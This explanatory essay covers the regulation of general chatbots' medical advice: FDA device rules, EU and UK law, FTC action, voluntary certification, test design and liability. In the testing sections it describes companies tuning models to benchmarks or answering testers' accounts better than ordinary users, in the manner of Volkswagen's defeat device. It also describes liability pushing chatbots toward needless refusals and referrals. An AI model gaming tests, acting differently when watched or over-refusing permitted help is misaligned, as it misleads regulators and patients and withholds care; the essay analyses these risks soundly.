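As of December 2026, a company can release a general chatbot in the United States, the European Union or Britain without showing a health regulator that its medical answers are safe, and without testing what people do with them. Health regulators decide what to inspect largely by what a product is for, and the makers of general chatbots say their products are not for diagnosis or treatment. Other laws limit what the companies can claim. A few private bodies certify health AI, but they mostly inspect how hospitals and developers are run.

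### When the FDA treats software as a device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such devices. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains the four conditions for this exclusion:

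1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace it.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

Products for the public fail the third condition. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as a device. One example in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, is software that lists suitable cholesterol drugs for a doctor to consider. That software can escape regulation, but a product that gave the same list to the patient would be a device. The distinction makes sense because a doctor may notice a bad suggestion. The FDA doesn't rely on doctors to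 do this in emergencies, so software for urgent decisions remains a device even if only doctors use it.

An app built to tell parents whether a feverish baby needs hospital care appears to be a medical device. The FDA may still not inspect it, because the agency chooses not to enforce its device rules for some low-risk software. The law also excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains.

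General chatbots are harder to classify because people use them for everything from recipes to chest pain. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can look beyond such a statement to how a company designs and markets a product. A company that invites people to connect their medical records has a weaker case for calling its chatbot a general tool, but the FDA has not said when a general chatbot becomes a medical device. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, in a regulated way.

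When regulation depends on intended use, a small company that openly says its app advises on symptoms, and wants to prove that it does so well, takes on the costs of a device maker. A much larger company can avoid those costs by using a disclaimer, even if it answers far more questions about symptoms.

### Testing a chatbot like a trainee doctor

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance or a change of policy, and that it doesn't settle whether the agency would need new legal powers. But the paper does show what an inspection might involve.

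*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes two scales on which the FDA would judge risk. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to directing someone's actions, to acting itself with or without a professional's supervision. The second is how much harm a wrong output could cause. A chatbot that explains the word "paracetamol" would be near the bottom of both scales. If it told a parent to keep an eight-week-old with a fever at home, it would be directing an action that could be fatal. The same chatbot could give both answers in one conversation, so it isn't obvious where the product as a whole belongs.

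The agency is considering a testing approach loosely based on how doctors qualify, with exams, supervised practice and later re-evaluation. The exam would be a benchmark. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the company would choose the rubric, the expert judges and the pass mark in advance. This would prevent it from choosing a pass mark after seeing the scores, but it could still choose an easy test.

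The FDA recognises that a benchmark may miss problems with real users, so it also lists ways to check performance in practice. A company could run the software on past patients' questions, or alongside clinicians without letting it affect care (a "shadow deployment"). Clinicians could judge its answers in real cases, or actors could play patients. The most demanding option is a study that follows new patients. Actors could test whether a chatbot asks how a headache started, but they follow a script. Only a study with ordinary users would show what people leave out and what they do with the advice, which were the main problems in the Oxford trial.

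Lenz mainly criticizes the FDA for not explaining how a company should decide what counts as good enough when the same question can produce different answers. It is easy to set a pass mark for a thermometer, which should be right to within a fraction of a degree, but for a chatbot somebody has to decide how many wrong doses per thousand answers are acceptable.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might have to repeat benchmarks periodically and have clinicians review samples of answers. Lenz writes that the agency has previously suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

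Even if the FDA goes ahead, rules could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says the agency issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance followed years later. The law firm also notes that the new paper doesn't say which AI functions count as devices. For general chatbots, that question matters more than the details of the tests. The FDA has received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In the US, states rather than the FDA license doctors, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over software that does a doctor's job.

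### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the purpose the maker states in its labels, instructions and advertising. If software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, Rule 11 generally puts it in class IIa or higher. It goes into class III, the strictest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the maker has to pay a notified body, a private certifier approved by a government, to examine the product. The maker must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died.

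None of this applies to a general chatbot with no stated medical purpose, but the EU's AI Act does. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The makers of the most powerful general models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents, which can include harm to someone's health. The Act puts stricter duties on AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

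Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also considers a product's intended purpose. In 2023 it said that a general language model was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it, but that a model adapted for medical use probably would be. Device makers must report serious incidents to the MHRA, and patients can report problems through its Yellow Card scheme. In September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

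### Claims that companies can't make

Some American states have passed laws on how companies can present their chatbots. Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has barred companies from using words in an AI product, or in its advertising, that imply that its health advice comes from a licensed professional. The boards that license doctors and nurses can enforce the law, so a company that called its chatbot an "AI nurse" would be taking a risk. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

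These laws prevent a real deception, but a chatbot that never claims to be a nurse can still get a dose wrong. The laws may also not last. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that states have kept passing AI laws despite a warning from President Trump, but a draft Senate bill would override them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same bill would give AI companies a duty of care, which might help patients more than a ban on chatbots using job titles.

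The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims by almost any company, whether or not its product is a medical device. It expects advertisers to have good scientific evidence for health claims, so a company that advertised its chatbot as "safer than your doctor" would need studies to support this. In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders against three firms that had falsely claimed to offer an AI marketing service that listened to people's conversations (FTC, 2026). The firms had to pay $930,000 in total. A month earlier, the FTC had sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers for allegedly sharing patients' data with advertisers and misleading customers. The company called the allegations "baseless" (Hughes, 2026, *FTC sues Hims & Hers over alleged privacy violations, deceptive billing practices*).

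None of these cases depended on whether medical advice was correct. The FTC could also act against wrong advice using its power over unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A parent can't easily avoid the harm when a chatbot confidently gives the wrong dose, but the company could argue that its chatbot helps far more people than it harms. The FTC would then need evidence on outcomes, which hardly anyone has collected.

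The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations and has subpoenaed both companies, the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. They also cover marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which cites Axios. The FTC has given few details, so it is unclear whether the inquiry includes medical answers. But the FTC can use subpoenas to obtain internal records that no outside researcher has seen.

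### Voluntary schemes

The main voluntary schemes for health AI are American. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a non-profit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. It designed a "model card", a standard form on which a developer describes a product's purpose, training data, test results and known risks. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, on how to choose and monitor AI tools. URAC, which once inspected health websites, now accredits organisations that develop or use health AI.

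| Scheme | What it examines | Who pays | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI model card | A product, as its developer describes it | The developer fills it in; members fund CHAI | The card, if the developer publishes it |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | How a hospital governs, monitors and reports problems with AI | The hospital | The guidance, but not how well a hospital follows it |
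| URAC accreditation | How an organisation manages risk, testing and oversight | The applicant | Who is accredited, but not the inspectors' detailed findings |

None of these involves an outsider reading a sample of a chatbot's answers to the public. They were mainly designed for hospitals, which, unlike a parent at home, have someone to read a model card, monitor a tool and stop using it. The model card resembles the disclosures of the old web codes, though its test results are much more useful than a copyright notice. The Joint Commission's guidance encourages hospitals to share reports of AI problems anonymously so that others can learn from them.

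CHAI's early plans included a network of assurance labs to test products for developers and hospitals. Pink Sheet's *AI Assurance Lab Concept Leaves Potential Regulatory Gap* noted that the FDA had no way to oversee such labs. If developers choose and pay the labs, lenient labs may get more work, which was part of the trouble with TRUSTe's privacy seal.

### Five ways of checking

Certification is only one way to keep a chatbot's medical advice safe. The table compares it with four others.

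| Option | Who must act on the result | How often to repeat it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | The user, who must notice it and choose accordingly | After every important change to the model | Pick a lenient certifier or tidy up the paperwork |
| Mandatory testing before release | The regulator, which can refuse permission | Before every new model | Train on the test, or deny any medical purpose |
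| Repeated outside tests with hidden questions | The company, or a regulator or buyer who can put pressure on it | Every month or so, and at each change | Recognise the tester, or collect the questions |
| Incident reporting | Someone who notices harm, then the company and regulator | Continuously | Define incidents narrowly or avoid looking for them |
| Legal liability | An injured person, who must sue | No schedule, since the threat is constant | Hide behind disclaimers, settle privately or refuse to help |

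Seals require more from users than other checks do, and users mostly ignored the ones on websites. Seals also suit products that change slowly. URAC accreditations typically last about three years, whereas free users of ChatGPT got two new models within a few months in 2026. An accreditor can reasonably certify how a company tests its models, but a seal on the answers would soon be out of date.

#### How many questions a test needs

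Mandatory testing doesn't depend on users noticing anything, because the regulator acts for them. But a test would have to be large to show that dangerous answers are rare. If a model gives no dangerous answers to n randomly chosen questions, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of dangerous answers is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 questions with no dangerous answers, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

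OpenAI says 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions in a week. If each asked just one, and only one answer in 10,000 were dangerous, 30,000 people would still get a dangerous answer. A doctor who spent five minutes on each answer would need 2,500 hours, well over a year's work, to check 30,000 answers. A model could grade the answers first, but doctors would still have to check some of the ones it passed.

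Testers can find faults faster by concentrating on dangerous situations, such as fever in a newborn or a sudden headache. The results don't estimate how often ordinary users get bad advice, but the company learns what to fix. Combining four ages, five temperatures and five sets of symptoms gives 100 versions of the fever question. In a few of them, changing one detail should change the chatbot's answer from reassurance to an urgent warning.

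Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. Suppose a model that isn't quite safe enough has a 10% chance of passing. If the company can submit five slightly different versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A regulator would therefore need to count the failed attempts too.

#### Keeping the questions secret

FDA scientists warned in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) that developers can tune a model to a particular test at the cost of its performance elsewhere. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but a tester has to send them to the company's own servers, so each question is secret only until it is used. A bank of 6,000 questions, each used once, would last a year at 500 a month. The tester could publish the used questions so that outsiders could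 check whether the questions and marking were fair.

A chatbot company could also give better answers to a tester's account than to ordinary users. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the cars had software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test was running. Testers could also get different answers by accident, because the version that researchers reach through a developer interface may lack the instructions, memory and web search of the consumer app. Testers can reduce both problems by using ordinary accounts. Testing the final product that users see, an FDA idea described by Lenz, would also help.

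Outside testers usually can't make a company do anything. Their results matter if a company fears bad publicity, a hospital writes them into a contract, or a regulator can demand changes. Without any of these, patients might just ignore a monthly league table.

#### Incidents that nobody reports

American medical device makers must normally report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA within 30 days of learning about them, but the maker of a general chatbot that isn't a medical device has no such duty. Even with a legal duty, many cases would go unreported, because parents and doctors often won't connect the harm with a chatbot.

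Counting reports can also mislead, so reports are better for finding new kinds of failure than for ranking products. A chatbot with ten times as many users will probably attract more reports even if it is safer, and so will a company that makes reporting easy. If regulators simply punish the company with the most reports, they encourage the others to stop looking for failures.

Unlike the old web publishers, chatbot companies can search their own conversations with users. A user may come back and write that the hospital said the dose was far too high. Software could pick out messages like this for a doctor to read. This search would miss anyone who never came back, including the worst cases, but it would not depend on users knowing where to complain.

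#### Who pays when advice causes harm

Legal liability gives companies a reason to be careful all the time, without anyone having to design a test. It works badly if courts don't know how to classify the harm. In 1991 an American appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable after two readers of its mushroom guide ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court treated the book's contents as ideas, to which product liability doesn't apply. The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in 2021 that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction.

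A wrong dose from a chatbot resembles these cases, but it comes from software that a company designed and can fix. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. It excludes pure information, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is a product or information. In May 2025, a US federal judge let a product liability case over a teenager's suicide go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI. The parties settled before the question went to trial.

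Where doctors use AI, they and the developers disagree about who should answer for its mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. Doctors have an obvious interest in this, but they are right that they can't inspect a model. When a parent asks a chatbot directly, no doctor shares the blame, so either the company compensates the family for a harmful mistake or the family bears the loss.

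Lawsuits are slow, and by the time a court rules, the company will have replaced the model several times. But the chat record shows exactly what the user asked and what the model replied, which is much better evidence than someone's memory of a web page. A family that sues would still have to show that they followed the advice and that it caused the harm.

### What an inspector could look at

Outside testers can see only a model's answers to their own questions. An inspector with a legal right to a company's records could see much more. For example, an inspector could ask OpenAI what share of health answers its monitors flag, then read some of the unflagged answers to find out what the monitors missed.

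The inspector could also read a random sample of real health conversations with the names removed. These would contain the questions people actually ask, with missing details and spelling mistakes. Hospital inspectors already do something similar when they follow individual patients' records through a hospital. But people tell chatbots things they haven't told their families, and removing a name doesn't always hide who someone is. Asking users for permission would protect them better, though the people who agreed might have less sensitive problems than those who refused.

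Other useful records include the results for models that the company decided not to release, its reasons for any decision to overrule safety staff, and what it did after each serious complaint. A company might have excellent written procedures and ignore them. An inspector would discover this faster by following ten complaints from start to finish than by reading the procedures. Inspectors would have to return regularly and have some power to order changes, or the company could treat their reports as advice.

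The FDA's discussion paper offers a weaker version of this for the models underneath medical products. According to Covington, a company such as OpenAI could voluntarily file information about its model with the agency, and device makers could refer to that information in their own applications. This would help a small firm that builds on another company's model and can't see inside it. But a developer could avoid questions by not filing.

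### Would stricter rules help patients?

The case for stricter rules is strongest where users can't protect themselves. People trusted doubtful AI answers nearly as much as good ones, and in a private chat there are no other readers to object. One bad update can also reach hundreds of millions of people within days, which no single web page could do. Voluntary promises are least reliable when a company is rushing to match a competitor, which is also when it is most likely to release an untested model.

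The first argument against drug-style approval is delay. If a regulator had taken six months to review the models that OpenAI released in spring 2026, people would have spent that time using an older one. OpenAI reported that its monitors flagged the new models' answers 71% less often, which suggests they flagged the older model's answers about three and a half times as often. Medicines rarely improve this fast, so a rule borrowed from drug approval could keep people on a worse product. A regulator could avoid some of the delay by approving small updates on a standard set of tests and reserving full reviews for bigger changes. It would then have to decide which changes are small, which is difficult because even a minor change in wording can alter how urgently a model tells people to seek care.

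Strict rules might also leave patients with fewer choices, mostly from the largest companies, because smaller organisations may be unable to afford the testing. A $1 million testing programme would be a minor expense for OpenAI, but it could bankrupt a patients' charity with an app for one rare disease.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, told the FDA that a badly calibrated regulatory system could delay patients' access to useful tools, and that generative AI could expand care in underserved communities. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but the argument deserves an answer, because someone who has no doctor nearby or can't afford to see one may have to guess without a chatbot.

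Suppose 1,000 such people ask a chatbot what to do. It leads 100 of them to a better decision than they would have made alone, and five to a dangerous one. Blocking the chatbot would protect the five but deprive the 100 of useful advice. A regulator would probably hear about the five, because their families might complain, but people who lost useful advice would not know what they had missed. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious.

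The argument depends on those numbers, which are invented. The Oxford trial found that people with chatbots made no better decisions than people using their normal sources. If that is still true, withholding a chatbot from someone with a search engine does little harm. But the models were from 2024, and the control group could read good advice in English on the NHS website. A person whose language has few reliable health sites might gain much more from a chatbot. The argument is about people like this, but no large trial has tested current models with them.

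Companies can withhold advice even without a ban. Liability law tends to punish a wrong answer more than an unhelpful one, so a company may train its chatbot to send everyone to a doctor. That does little harm to someone who lives next door to a clinic, but it is poor advice for a parent four hours away who needs to know whether tonight's fever can wait until morning. Regulators would make this worse if they measured only dangerous reassurance, so they would have to count unnecessary referrals and refusals too.

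Lawmakers could try to regulate only the risky answers, leaving chatbots free to explain what a fever is but requiring evidence before they advise a parent to stay at home. This would be in line with the FDA's two scales. But parents don't separate these two kinds of answer. Someone who asks what counts as a fever is usually taking a temperature at the time, and will next ask whether to worry.
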